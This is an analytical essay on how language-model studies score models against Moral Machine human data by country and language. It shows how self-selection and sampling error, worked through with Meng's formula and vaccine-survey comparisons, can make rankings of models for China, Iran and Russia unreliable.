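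Visitors to the Moral Machine could follow that rule by always letting the car stay on course. Doing so would have increased the effect of inaction and contributed nothing to the effects of age, sex or status. The worldwide effect of inaction is weak and varies by only about 0.1 between countries, so visitors who consistently applied the rule were probably a small minority everywhere, unless many others preferred to swerve. People may like the rule when it is written down as a policy but not think of it while choosing between two pictures.

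Bigman and Gray surveyed only Americans and Britons, and they acknowledge that moral preferences may vary across cultures. After the orphanage experiment, Gold and colleagues asked participants how right or wrong it was to divert the ball, and 31% of the Chinese chose the neutral midpoint, compared with 4% of the British. Part of this difference is probably due to how people use rating scales, since East Asians tend to choose the middle more often. Whatever the reason, people who would have chosen a middle option had to pick a side on the Moral Machine, and China's profile may contain more of their choices than Britain's.

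## How language-model studies use the country data

Researchers who give the Moral Machine's dilemmas to language models keep the forced choice, though many models refuse to decide who should die. They compute a model's preferences from its choices and measure how far these are from a human target, which may be the worldwide average or the average for a cluster of countries, the countries that share a language, or a single country. Respondents in China, Iran and Russia influence the worldwide average only in proportion to their numbers, but the narrower targets depend directly on who answered from particular countries.

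### Comparisons with the worldwide average

*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) was the first study of this kind and covered OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2. These models needed text, so Takemoto described who would die and who would survive in each dilemma's two cases, and asked which case was "better for autonomous driving". Takemoto gave GPT-4 10,000 dilemmas and the other models 50,000 each. PaLM 2 almost always made a clear choice, the two OpenAI models about 95% of the time and Llama 2 about 80%. A larger Llama 2 refused to answer nearly every dilemma, so Takemoto left it out.

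Takemoto then computed nine AMCEs for each model and measured their Euclidean distance from the worldwide human values. Takemoto did not first convert the AMCEs to z-scores, which Awad and colleagues had done for countries. The two OpenAI models were closest to the human values and PaLM 2 was furthest. GPT-4's preferences mostly matched people's but were stronger, especially for saving humans over pets and for saving larger groups. PaLM 2 slightly favored saving the smaller group. When Takemoto asked for a reason, PaLM 2 often answered, falsely, that fewer people would die. Its AMCE for number may therefore reflect a misreading of the dilemma more than a moral preference.

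*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the test to 52 models with the same prompt and formula. A GPT-4 version from January 2024 had the smallest distance, 0.6, and two small versions of Google's Gemma 2 had the largest, about 2.0. Among models of known size, larger ones tended to be closer to people (a rank correlation of −0.54). New versions were not reliably closer than old ones. For example, the distance rose from 0.8 to 1.6 when Meta updated its 8-billion-parameter model from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1.

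A follow-up from the same research group, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), found a more regular pattern, a power law in which each doubling of a model's size reduces the distance by roughly the same percentage. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) also uses the combined human answers to test whether models trained on different moral principles judge the dilemmas differently.

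The distances are easier to interpret when compared with that of a model that chooses at random. All its AMCEs would be zero, so its distance would depend only on the human values. Ahmad and Takemoto give rounded human values of about 0.6 for species and number, 0.5 for age, 0.4 for lawfulness, 0.3 for status, 0.2 for fitness, and 0.1 each for sex and for pedestrians over passengers. The effect of staying on course is too weak to matter here.

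random distance = √(0.36 + 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01) = √1.28 ≈ 1.13

Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, both at a distance of 1.2, were slightly further from people's answers than coin flips would be. The two small Gemma 2 models were much further away, partly because they preferred to save smaller groups. A model can therefore improve its score either by agreeing with people more or by being less decisive.

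Who answered from Iran hardly affects a worldwide target. About 6,600 of the 2.3 million respondents were in Iran, according to a rough estimate based on the site's trolley problems. If everyone answered equally often, an error of 0.15 in Iran's age effect would change the worldwide age effect by 0.15 × 6,600 / 2,300,000, or about 0.0004. Russia's larger sample has more influence. The worldwide target still comes from mostly young, mostly male volunteers, and it hides differences between countries, which Ahmad and Takemoto call a key limitation of their study.

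Developers have since replaced nearly all of these models, so the individual distances are mainly a record of 2023 and 2024.

### Comparisons with a cluster

Vida and colleagues asked whether a model's choices change with the language of the prompt, and whether its choices in each language match the preferences of people who speak it. They tested twelve models in the site's ten languages, which include Chinese and Russian but not Persian. They generated 6,500 dilemmas with the Moral Machine's code, reused its translations, and told each model that it was a self-driving car and had to type "1" or "2". Five models almost never produced usable answers, which left seven.

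Their measure is the root mean squared error, which is Takemoto's distance divided by √9, or 3:

RMSE = √{[(m1 − h1)² + … + (m9 − h9)²] / 9}

Here m is the model's AMCE for an attribute and h is the human AMCE from the Western, Eastern or Southern cluster. Vida and colleagues assign each language to the cluster that contains most of the countries where it is official. Each country or territory counts equally, so Macao has as much weight as mainland China in placing Chinese in the Eastern cluster. Five of the six countries listed for Russian are in the Western cluster, so the study compares a model's answers in Russian with an average that also covers the United States, Britain and Germany. A model that perfectly matched the respondents recorded in Russia could still get a poor score.

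Gemini 1.0 Pro had the lowest overall error, 0.299. Three models that chose almost at random had errors between 0.319 and 0.336, lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.394. Vida and colleagues warn that these low errors do not mean that the three models share people's preferences. Across the seven models, 28% of sessions in Russian were unusable, compared with 7% in Chinese and 1% in English.

Vida and colleagues conclude that the models do not reflect the moral outlook of the people who speak each language. Their results show large mismatches, but the Russian comparison cannot show whether the models reflect the outlook of Russian speakers, because its target was not specific to them.

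The results also depend heavily on the prompt. In Vida and colleagues' study, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had an error of 0.672, about 2.0 on Takemoto's scale, and its answers favoured saving pets over humans. In Ahmad and Takemoto's study, its distance was 0.7 and its answers favoured humans. Vida and colleagues suspect that asking for the "better" case, as Takemoto did, influences the answer. Llama 3 may also have misinterpreted their prompt, which told it to choose a scenario by number. If it gave the number of the group to save, the analysis would have counted that group as its victims.

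### MultiTP and its 107 languages

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* introduced a much larger set of dilemmas, called MultiTP. The researchers wrote 460 dilemmas in English and translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate. They asked each version twice, swapping the order of the two options, for a total of 460 × 107 × 2 = 98,440 questions. To discourage refusals, they ended the prompt with the start of an answer, which said that the car "should save", and had the model complete it.

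MultiTP's dilemmas cover species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. Most vary one attribute and hold the others equal, as in a choice between two girls and two elderly women. MultiTP leaves out lawfulness, staying on course, and pedestrians versus passengers. China and Iran are near opposite ends of the international ranking on sparing pedestrians, so the score omits one of the clearest differences between them.

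For each attribute, the researchers record the share of choices that spared the usual favourite, such as the young. Six shares describe the model and six describe people. The misalignment score (MIS) is the distance between them:

MIS = √[(p1 − q1)² + (p2 − q2)² + … + (p6 − q6)²]

Here p is the model's share and q is the human share. The score runs from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. It is not comparable with Takemoto's distance, because a difference of 0.20 between two AMCEs is a difference of 0.10 between the corresponding shares. A misalignment score of 0.6 means a typical gap of 0.6/√6, or about 24 percentage points, on each attribute, whereas a Takemoto distance of 0.6 means a typical gap of 0.6/√9 = 0.20 in AMCE, or 10 percentage points in the shares.

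The team tested 19 models. Llama 3.1 70B had the best overall score, 0.55, followed by two Llama 3 models at 0.56 and 0.57. GPT-4 scored 0.81 and GPT-4o Mini came last with 1.45. GPT-4o Mini tended to choose the same side every time, while people were divided. It always saved humans over pets, for example.

A random model would have done about as well as the winner. It would spare each side half the time, so its gap on each attribute would be half the human AMCE. With the same rounded worldwide values as before, its score would be:

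½ × √(0.36 + 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) = ½ × √1.11 ≈ 0.53

Dao-Sy and colleagues, who use the same score, also note that models get lower scores for less extreme decisions. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what people prefer, unless it is clearly below the score for random choice.

### Matching languages to countries

The Moral Machine sorted people by country, but MultiTP sorts a model's answers by language. To score a model on a country with several languages, the MultiTP researchers suggest averaging its scores in those languages, weighted by the number of first-language speakers in the country:

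country score = w1 × (score in language 1) + w2 × (score in language 2) + …

The weights add up to 1. The researchers took the main languages of each country from Wikipedia. For Chinese, Persian and Russian, the result is uneven:

| Language | Only language listed for | One of several listed for |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, simplified | China, Hong Kong, Macao | Singapore, Brunei |
| Chinese, traditional | Taiwan | none |
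| Persian | Iran | none |
| Russian | Russia | Kazakhstan, Armenia, Azerbaijan |

The same model answers, in simplified Chinese, are used to score the model for China, Hong Kong and Macao, although people in Hong Kong and Macao mostly read traditional characters. Any difference between the three scores therefore comes entirely from the human data. A change in who answered from mainland China, or in how many people there used a VPN, would change China's score even if the model's answers stayed the same.

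Persian represents only Iran on the list, and Pashto is the only language listed for Afghanistan, although many Afghans speak Dari, the local form of Persian. The mismatch is bigger in Iran itself, because the Moral Machine had no Persian version. Iran's score therefore compares a model's response to Persian text with choices that people in Iran made from pictures or in a foreign language.

Russian is the only language listed for Russia, so the country's many minority languages have no influence on the score. Only Belarusian is listed for Belarus, although most people there speak Russian at home. For Kazakhstan, the method scores a model separately in Kazakh and Russian and then averages the two scores, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel out. Suppose 70% of human choices spared the young, and a model spared them 60% of the time in Kazakh and 80% in Russian. If each language had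 half the speakers, the model's average answer would match the human figure exactly, but its average error would still be ten percentage points. The Moral Machine has no separate figures for Kazakh and Russian speakers, so the model would get this error even if the two groups differed in exactly the same way as its answers.

The MultiTP researchers call this method tentative and do not use it in their main analysis. They also warn that precise conclusions about countries are difficult because their translations do not distinguish between dialects. They do not explain how they combine the human figures from countries that share a language, so it is unclear how much the score for Chinese reflects respondents in mainland China rather than Hong Kong or Singapore.

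### What MultiTP found for Chinese, Persian and Russian

The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish, where lower scores mean closer agreement with human preferences. At least part of the good result in Chinese could come from how China's respondents answered, rather than from anything the model learned about them. Their recorded preferences for the young and for larger groups are weak, and a model without clear preferences scores better against weak ones. If China's AMCEs were 0.35 for age and 0.40 for number, with the other four at their worldwide values, a random model would score about 0.44 for China, down from 0.53.

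*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* gives no separate scores for Persian or Russian, although both contribute to the overall results and to a shaded world map. It groups languages by how similarly a model answered in them. Persian and Russian were in one group and Chinese in another for Llama 3.1 70B, while all three were in different groups for GPT-4. Because the groups change with the model, they reflect each model more than the cultures.

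The quality checks also covered the three languages unequally. Paid raters gave the Russian translations an average of 4.78 out of 5, based on two responses, and the simplified Chinese ones 4.63, based on five. They rated 44 languages, but not Persian. The researchers also reworded the prompts in 14 languages, including Chinese but not Persian or Russian, to see whether two Llama models would change their answers. About 76% of the dilemmas got the same answer in at least four of the five rewordings.

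Across all 107 languages, most models' scores were almost unrelated to the number of speakers. The team takes this as a sign that models are not less aligned in less widely spoken languages. That conclusion depends on the human targets being equally accurate in every language. If the target for a language with few speakers comes from a few unusual respondents, a low score in that language does not show that the model serves its speakers well.

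### Comparisons with single countries

Ng and Kasneci test whether a model puts countries in the right order, rather than measuring distances. They wrote nine situations in which a robot must choose which party to help first, and collected 57,600 decisions from GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The prompts were in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. In three of the four types of prompt, they told the model that it was in the country and mainly served local citizens.

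They then compared the countries in pairs. If the Moral Machine's preference for the young is weaker in China than in Mexico, for example, the robot should help the young less often in China. Their main statistic is Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

The overall result was only 0.086, where 1 means every pair is in the right order. Mistral Large did best, with 0.315. The models' choices for China also varied with the setting. The robot strongly favoured the young in 14 of 16 tests about care, but leaned towards older people in 13 of 16 tests about public services.

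Using only the order of countries removes any error that is the same everywhere. For example, τ would not change if volunteers in all four countries favoured the young too strongly by the same amount. The order could still be wrong if the site recruited a different sort of person in China than in Mexico.

Only prompts that included examples of each country's tendencies consistently improved the match, and Ng and Kasneci had written those examples to fit the Moral Machine scores. The improvement shows that models can follow such a description, but not that the description is accurate. If China's respondents were unrepresentative, the same prompt would give a robot the preferences of an unusual group and present them as typical of China.

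Dao-Sy and colleagues use the World Values Survey to describe a country to a model, without showing it the Moral Machine figures. The model answers as four invented people, three representing age groups and one the country as a whole. A further step pulls each new decision towards the average of earlier ones for the same country. The method lowered the misalignment score of all seven models they tested, averaged over twenty countries with 310 dilemmas each. Microsoft's Phi-4 went from 0.454 to 0.346, and Llama 3.3 70B from 0.849 to 0.668.

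Most of this improvement does not seem to come from information about the particular country. When Dao-Sy and colleagues gave two Qwen2.5 models the profile of a random or very different country, the scores worsened by at most 0.003 for the smaller model and about 0.02 for the larger one. The full method had improved the smaller model's score by roughly 0.09.

Their design also uses two different samples for the same country. The personas summarise people who answered a national survey, while the target summarises volunteers who took an online quiz. Even if a persona described China's population perfectly, it would score lower wherever the volunteers differed from that population.

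*SimBench* (2025) comes closest to describing the respondents accurately. It tests whether models can predict how groups of people answer, and its Moral Machine questions were answered by 492,921 "volunteer participants from all over the world", grouped by country. The default instruction tells the model that it is a user of the Moral Machine website. A prediction for Iran is therefore about Iranians who used the site, which is the group the data cover.

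### Assigned nationalities and other human data

Some recent studies give models a nationality but compare their answers with surveys other than the Moral Machine. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), the researchers told models that they were Chinese citizens, American citizens or neither, and questioned them in Chinese and English. They compared the models' answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American participants who completed a questionnaire on moral values, and with those of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American participants in the World Values Survey.

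*Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gives six models personas from various countries and compares their answers with people's answers to a moral questionnaire. For Russia, the average difference ranged from 0.622 for a small Qwen model to 4.174 for a small Mistral model. For Belgium, it ranged from 0.358 to 3.092, so the difference varied far more between models than between these two countries.

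Telling a model to answer as a certain kind of person can also exaggerate differences between groups. Dao-Sy and colleagues cite a finding by Kim and colleagues that such instructions change models' choices on the Moral Machine more than people's choices vary with the same characteristics. A model told that it is Russian may therefore overstate how Russia's respondents differ from others, even if it gets the direction of the difference right.

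### What the studies say about the respondents

Most of these studies discuss some limits of the human data:

| Study | Human target | Limits that the researchers discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Takemoto | Worldwide average | Cultural differences; forced choices |
| Ahmad and Takemoto | Worldwide average | Cultural differences; forced choices |
| Vida and colleagues | Cluster | Differences within clusters |
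| *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* | Countries, matched to languages | Cultural bias; forced choices; matching languages to countries |
| Ng and Kasneci | Country | Averages are not moral rules; use in a different setting |
| Dao-Sy and colleagues | Country | Differences within countries; majority views are not automatically legitimate |

None of the six studies discusses self-selection, locating people by internet address, or VPNs when explaining its choice of human data. SimBench does at least use the word "volunteer", which indicates that the participants chose to take part.

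The MultiTP researchers call the human answers "the ground truth for alignment". A few sentences later they say that the data describe people's responses and do not prescribe how systems should act. These statements are compatible, since an accurate record of what people chose need not be a good guide to what a car should do. But the caveat only separates what people prefer from what is right. It doesn't address the difference between the preferences of the site's visitors and those of a country's population. Dao-Sy and colleagues' warning that "alignment is not legitimacy" has the same limitation, because they too describe their method as reporting what a population said.

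### Whether the early-adopter defence carries over

Awad and colleagues defended their sample as similar to the people who would buy driverless cars first. A similar argument could apply to language models, because people who played an online quiz in 2016 and 2017 were probably similar to the first chatbot users, who also tended to be young, educated and comfortable with technology. A developer could therefore learn something from the Russian data about how such users in Russia might judge a dilemma.

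The studies' claims extend beyond the people who answered the Moral Machine. Vida and colleagues compare models with "people speaking the language", and Dao-Sy and colleagues compare them with a country's population. A score labelled "Iran" therefore covers people who had never heard of the site, could not read any of its languages or had no internet connection.

The defence is weakest when a model makes decisions about people who don't use it. The robot in Ng and Kasneci's study has to choose between residents in dementia therapy, between a child and a grandparent, and between a young jobless adult and an older one with chronic needs. Very few people in the older groups are likely to have played the Moral Machine. Age made little difference to respondents' choices, but that finding covers only older people who chose to play.

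The argument is even harder to make for China and Iran because of VPNs. People who need a VPN to reach a foreign chatbot are among its most likely users there, and they resemble the people whose answers the Moral Machine may have counted in another country because they used a VPN. Even if a study set out to represent chatbot users, the national figures could be missing many of the relevant respondents.

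### The case for using the data anyway

The strongest argument for using the Moral Machine data is that no other collection matches its combination of size, coverage and controlled questions. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* lists earlier datasets for comparing models with people's moral views and opinions. The largest has 1.7 million human responses, and several have fewer than 12,000. The Moral Machine has about 40 million, with usable samples from 130 countries. The World Values Survey covers about 66 countries and territories, according to Dao-Sy and colleagues.

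Randomly varying the attributes is also useful because researchers can generate new dilemmas with the same structure for a model. The MultiTP researchers produced their questions for the study, so models could not have memorised those exact questions during training. Survey questions about values lack the structure of these dilemmas, and their answers are hard to convert into a choice between two groups.

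Ng and Kasneci add that without some reference point, researchers could not tell whether a model treats all countries alike. They propose treating the scores as a descriptive baseline that others can revise. This is a good argument for using the data to look for problems. Nearly half of their tests on group size produced identical results for all four countries, which researchers can see without an exact figure for China.

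Imperfect human data can also reveal a model's large errors. If a model consistently saves pets over humans, no plausible correction for who visited the site would make its choices match the public's. The data are much less suitable for deciding whether a model that spares the young 65% of the time is closer to people in China than one that spares them 70% of the time. The random sample of trolley answers from China differed from the site's by six percentage points, more than the five-point gap between those two models.

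## How far sampling error can move a model's score

On one trolley problem, the site's Chinese visitors differed from a random sample of people in China by six percentage points. To tell whether an error of that size could reverse the ranking of two language models, a researcher has to know what causes errors in the human figures and how they affect a model's score. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives an exact formula for the error of a self-selected sample.

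### Meng's identity

Suppose that each of the N people in a population has a value, such as their own age effect averaged over every dilemma they could have seen, and that n of them take part. Then:

error = ρ × σ × √[(N − n) / n]

The error is the participants' average minus the population's average. The standard deviation σ measures how much the value varies from person to person. The correlation ρ relates a person's value to whether they take part (1 if they do, 0 if they don't), so it is positive if people with larger values are more likely to take part.

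To derive the formula, let f be n/N, the share of people who take part. The participants' average is the population average of (taking part × value), divided by f. Subtracting the population's average value leaves the covariance between taking part and value, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, which are √[f(1 − f)] for taking part and σ for value. Dividing √[f(1 − f)] by f gives √[(1 − f)/f], which equals √[(N − n)/n].

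None of this depends on how people came to take part. For the Moral Machine, ρ therefore reflects every reason why someone's answers are missing from their country's figures: they never saw a link, couldn't read the site's languages, gave up on a slow connection or answered through a foreign VPN server. It does not reflect careless clicks, the effect of forced choices, or answers from people in other countries who were counted in the wrong country because they used a VPN.

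Under random sampling, ρ is around 1/√N, so it shrinks as the population grows and cancels out the N in the formula. When people choose whether to take part, ρ need not shrink this way. With the same ρ and the same number of participants, a country with four times the population has about twice the error. The sample alone isn't enough to estimate ρ, because it has no answers from people who didn't take part.

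### An example for China

In this example, N is 700 million, slightly fewer than the 731 million people online in China in January 2017. The number of respondents from China is unpublished, so the 10,000 used here is an assumption, as are the correlation of 0.0005 and the standard deviation of 0.4 for individual age effects.

√[(700,000,000 − 10,000) / 10,000] ≈ 264.6

error = 0.0005 × 264.6 ≈ 0.132 standard deviations

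error in the AMCE = 0.132 × 0.4 ≈ 0.053

error in the share of choices = 0.053 / 2 ≈ 0.0265

The site's estimate of how often people in China spare the young would be off by about 2.6 percentage points, or 0.132 standard deviations. A random sample of m people is typically off by 1/√m standard deviations, so the estimate from these 10,000 volunteers is about as accurate as one from 1/0.132², or 57, randomly chosen people, which is called their effective sample size.

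A correlation as small as 0.0005 can matter, because when so few people take part, even extreme self-selection produces a small correlation. If half the population had large effects and half had small ones, the correlation could be at most about 0.004. A correlation of 0.0005 would mean that the half with large effects was about 30% more likely to take part, and so made up 56.6% of the players. For comparison, men outnumbered women by more than two to one among the site's survey-takers.

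More players of the same kind would not reduce this error. If ten times as many people took part and the 30% difference remained, the half with large effects would still make up 56.6% of the players and the error would still be 0.053. Only the standard error would shrink, from 0.004 to about 0.001, which would make the wrong figure look more precise. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

The same correlation implies a different gap in the likelihood of taking part in each country. If 6,600 of roughly 42 million Iranians online took part, a correlation of 0.0005 would mean that the half with large effects was only 8% more likely to take part than the other half. Differences in likelihood are therefore easier to compare between countries than correlations are.

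### Surveys with a known answer

Meng estimated ρ for the 2016 US presidential election by comparing a large survey with the results in each state. For support for Donald Trump, ρ was about −0.005, meaning his voters were less likely to be recorded as such. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would give an estimate as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400. By coincidence, the Moral Machine also had 2.3 million users.

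For Hillary Clinton's supporters, the correlations in the same survey centred on zero. So a sample can be much better on one question than on another, and ρ may differ among the nine effects in a country's profile.

The errors can be much larger than in the example for China. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, studied three surveys that asked American adults in early 2021 whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. They compared the answers with official vaccination counts:

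| Survey | Responses | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 per round | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey, run by Ipsos, was the most accurate. Ipsos had recruited its panel from a random sample of postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home. The survey's margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. In April, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10. The official counts may be slightly wrong, but even if they were off by 5%, the Facebook survey's estimate would be 14 to 20 points too high.

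The large surveys also ranked places poorly. In March 2021, Kendall's τ between the Facebook survey's ranking of American states and the official one was only 0.31, so about a third of the pairs of states were in the wrong order. By May, τ had risen to 0.78, with about one pair in nine in the wrong order. Ng and Kasneci use only the order of countries, but this gives limited protection against sampling error, which can vary enough between places to distort a ranking even within one country.

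### Errors of a realistic size for the three countries

The trolley problems provide a rough check on the example for China. If the random sample's 52% for Switch is correct, the site was off by six points, or 0.12 standard deviations (0.06/0.50), close to the 0.13 in the example. That error implies an effective sample size of about 69. This estimate is uncertain because the random sample has its own margin of error, the wording differed, and the site may have had as few as 200 Chinese respondents for these problems.

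If 75% of Russian respondents on the Moral Machine site had chosen an option that 63% of the random sample chose, the site's figure would be off by about 0.25 standard deviations. A random sample of 16 people would typically be off by as much, so the site's effective sample size would be 16.

There is no random sample to compare with Iran's figures, so the error can only be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose that 10% of Iranians online could read one of the site's languages, that 80% of the players could, and that the age effect differed by 0.15 between people who could and people who couldn't. The AMCE would be off by (0.80 − 0.10) × 0.15, or 0.105, and the share by about five percentage points. Chance could add to this error. If Iran had only 101 respondents, and each judged two dilemmas about age, the standard error of the share would be about 3.5 percentage points.

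### How the error reaches a model's score

A misalignment score is the length of a line between a model's shares and the human ones. By the triangle inequality, moving the human end by some distance can't change the score by more than that distance. If all six human shares are off by 0.0265, as in the example for China, the human end moves by:

√6 × 0.0265 ≈ 0.065

One model's score could be up to 0.065 too high and another's up to 0.065 too low. The order of two models is therefore guaranteed only if their scores differ by more than 0.13.

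The threshold is different for other formulas. Takemoto's distance uses nine AMCEs, whose errors are twice as large as those in the shares, so two models' distances must differ by more than 2 × √9 × 0.053, or about 0.32, to guarantee their order. Vida and colleagues' root mean squared error is a third of that distance, so its threshold is about 0.11. The table gives the gap that guarantees the order of two models for four sizes of error. Its last column shows how many of the 171 pairs among the 19 models scored in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* have a large enough gap.

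| Error in every human share | Misalignment score | Takemoto's distance | Root mean squared error | Pairs with a large enough gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point (half the population 10% likelier to take part) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 153 |
| 2.6 points (example for China) | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 125 |
| 6 points (trolley gap for China) | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 70 |
| 12 points (hypothetical gap for Russia) | 0.59 | 1.44 | 0.48 | 15 |

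The last two rows are deliberately pessimistic because they apply a difference on one trolley problem to all six or nine attributes. Individual answers to that problem are all-or-nothing and probably vary more than people's average preferences do. If only one share were off by six points, a gap of 0.12 in misalignment scores would be enough.

The thresholds also assume the worst case, in which the error moves the human figures towards one model and away from the other. But models often differ from people in similar ways, so an error in the human figures would raise or lower both models' distances together. For example, averaged over languages, Llama 3.1 70B spared women in 84.6% of choices between the sexes and Llama 3 70B in 91.4%, compared with roughly 55% for people worldwide. Based on the two models' averages and rounded worldwide human values, an error of length 0.065 could change the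 gap between their distances by only about 0.015, compared with 0.13 in the worst case. Anyone can calculate this tighter limit if researchers publish a model's six shares as well as its score.

### Which published comparisons hold up

None of these studies publishes a table of scores for China, Iran and Russia, so this section uses the nearest available figures, the 19 overall scores in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*. These scores are averages across languages, and the same thresholds apply to them if no language's human target is off by more than the assumed error.

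The top three models, at 0.55, 0.56 and 0.57, are too close to rank even with an error of one point. Llama 3.1 70B's lead of 0.26 over GPT-4 is large enough to rank the two if the error is 2.6 points, but not if it is six. Its lead of 0.90 over GPT-4o Mini is large enough in every row of the table.

Llama 3.1 70B's score of 0.38 in Chinese is 0.06 below the estimated 0.44 for random choices, which is too small a difference to guarantee that the model does better than chance. The 0.20 gap between its Chinese and English scores is large enough to guarantee a real difference if both human targets are off by 2.6 points, but not if both are off by six.

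Most of the improvements that Dao-Sy and colleagues report are of similar size. Their method lowered Phi-4's average score by 0.108, which is just under the 0.13 threshold, and Llama 3.3 70B's by 0.181, which is above 0.13 but below 0.29. The smallest of their seven models improved by 3%, which would be less than 0.13 even from the worst possible score of 2.45. These comparisons are cautious because the scores are averages over twenty countries, and the errors would have their full effect only if they all went in the same direction. Phi-4's lead of 0.322 over Llama 3.3 70B when both use the method is a stronger result because it is large enough even for the six-point error.

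In Vida and colleagues' study, Gemini 1.0 Pro led GPT-3.5 Turbo by 0.095 and Llama 3 70B by 0.373. If the human targets were off by as much as China's in the example, Gemini's lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo would be uncertain, but Llama 3 would still be clearly behind both. If they were off by as much as Russia's in the hypothetical case, even Gemini's lead over Llama 3 would be uncertain.

A tenfold difference in model size is too small to show up reliably when two models are compared. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* reports that a model ten times larger is about 21% closer to the worldwide human values. From a starting distance of 1.0, that is a reduction of 0.21, which is less than the 0.32 needed to tell two models apart reliably if a country target has the 2.6-point error. A hundredfold increase in size would reduce the distance by about 0.37, which is enough.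 The trend was estimated from 75 model configurations, so it does not depend on how any two of them rank.

In Ahmad and Takemoto's study, the jump from 0.8 to 1.6 when Meta updated its small Llama 3 model would be too large to put down to sampling error, even with the six-point error. Sampling error could account for the difference of 0.2 to 0.3 between Claude 3 Sonnet and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even with the 2.6-point error.

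The 0-to-1 scores that Ng and Kasneci use magnify errors because the site divides each AMCE by the range between countries. For age, that range is at most 0.285, so an AMCE error of 0.053 shifts the score by at least 0.19. China scores 0.10 and the United States 0.63, a gap of at most 0.15 in AMCE. If the range is close to its maximum, two opposite errors of 0.053 could narrow that gap by 0.106, but China would still rank below the United States. Two opposite errors of 0.12, the AMCE equivalent of six percentage points, could reverse the order.

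Sampling error is less likely to overturn a large mismatch on a single attribute than an overall ranking. Llama 3.1 70B spared women about 30 percentage points more often than people did worldwide. Even if the human share were off by 12 points, a gap of about 18 points would remain.

### What would reduce the error

Reweighting each country's respondents to match its census could remove part of the error. Meng's formula also covers weighted averages:

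error = ρw × σ × √[(1 − f + CV²) / f]

Here ρw is the correlation that remains after weighting, and CV is the standard deviation of the participants' weights divided by their mean. Very uneven weights increase the error unless they also reduce the correlation enough to compensate. If CV is 1 and few people take part, weighting reduces the error only if it lowers the correlation by more than 29%.

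The vaccine surveys show how little weighting can achieve. The Census survey weighted its answers by education and race, among other things, and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one round of Axios–Ipsos using only age and sex, much as the Facebook survey did. The reweighted estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey, so careful recruitment mattered more than the choice of weights.

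For the Moral Machine, census weights could not remove Iran's language barrier or bring back Chinese respondents whose answers a VPN had placed abroad.

An error range for the human target would show which model rankings depend on error in the target, though it would not correct that error. The range must allow for self-selection, which an ordinary 95% interval does not. In the example for China, that interval would be about ±0.008 around an AMCE that is wrong by 0.053. Meng suggests borrowing plausible values of the correlation ρ from similar studies whose true error is known. For China, researchers could move each human share up and down by the six points seen in the trolley problem, and report each model's best and worst scores. But a correlation measured on one question may not apply to another, as the difference between Trump's and Clinton's supporters shows.

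A small probability sample would address self-selection most directly. If 1,000 randomly chosen people in China each judged one dilemma about age, and 66% spared the young, the standard error would be √(0.66 × 0.34 / 1,000), or 1.5 percentage points. With errors of that size on all six attributes, the error in the human target would typically have a length of about 0.037, compared with 0.065 in the example and 0.147 with the six-point error. Asking each person more questions would reduce the error further.

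Researchers could also give the site's own dilemmas to such a sample and use the differences in answers to correct the existing data. Unlike the trolley problems, this would show whether, for example, the preference for the young is more distorted than the preference for larger groups.

People selected at random can still refuse to answer. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized online vaccine surveys, and two missed the official figure. In Iran and China, people who distrust official-looking surveys might refuse more often, which would bring self-selection back on a smaller scale. A new sample would also measure people's current views rather than their views in 2016 and 2017, and it would still force respondents to choose who dies unless researchers added an option to treat both groups equally.
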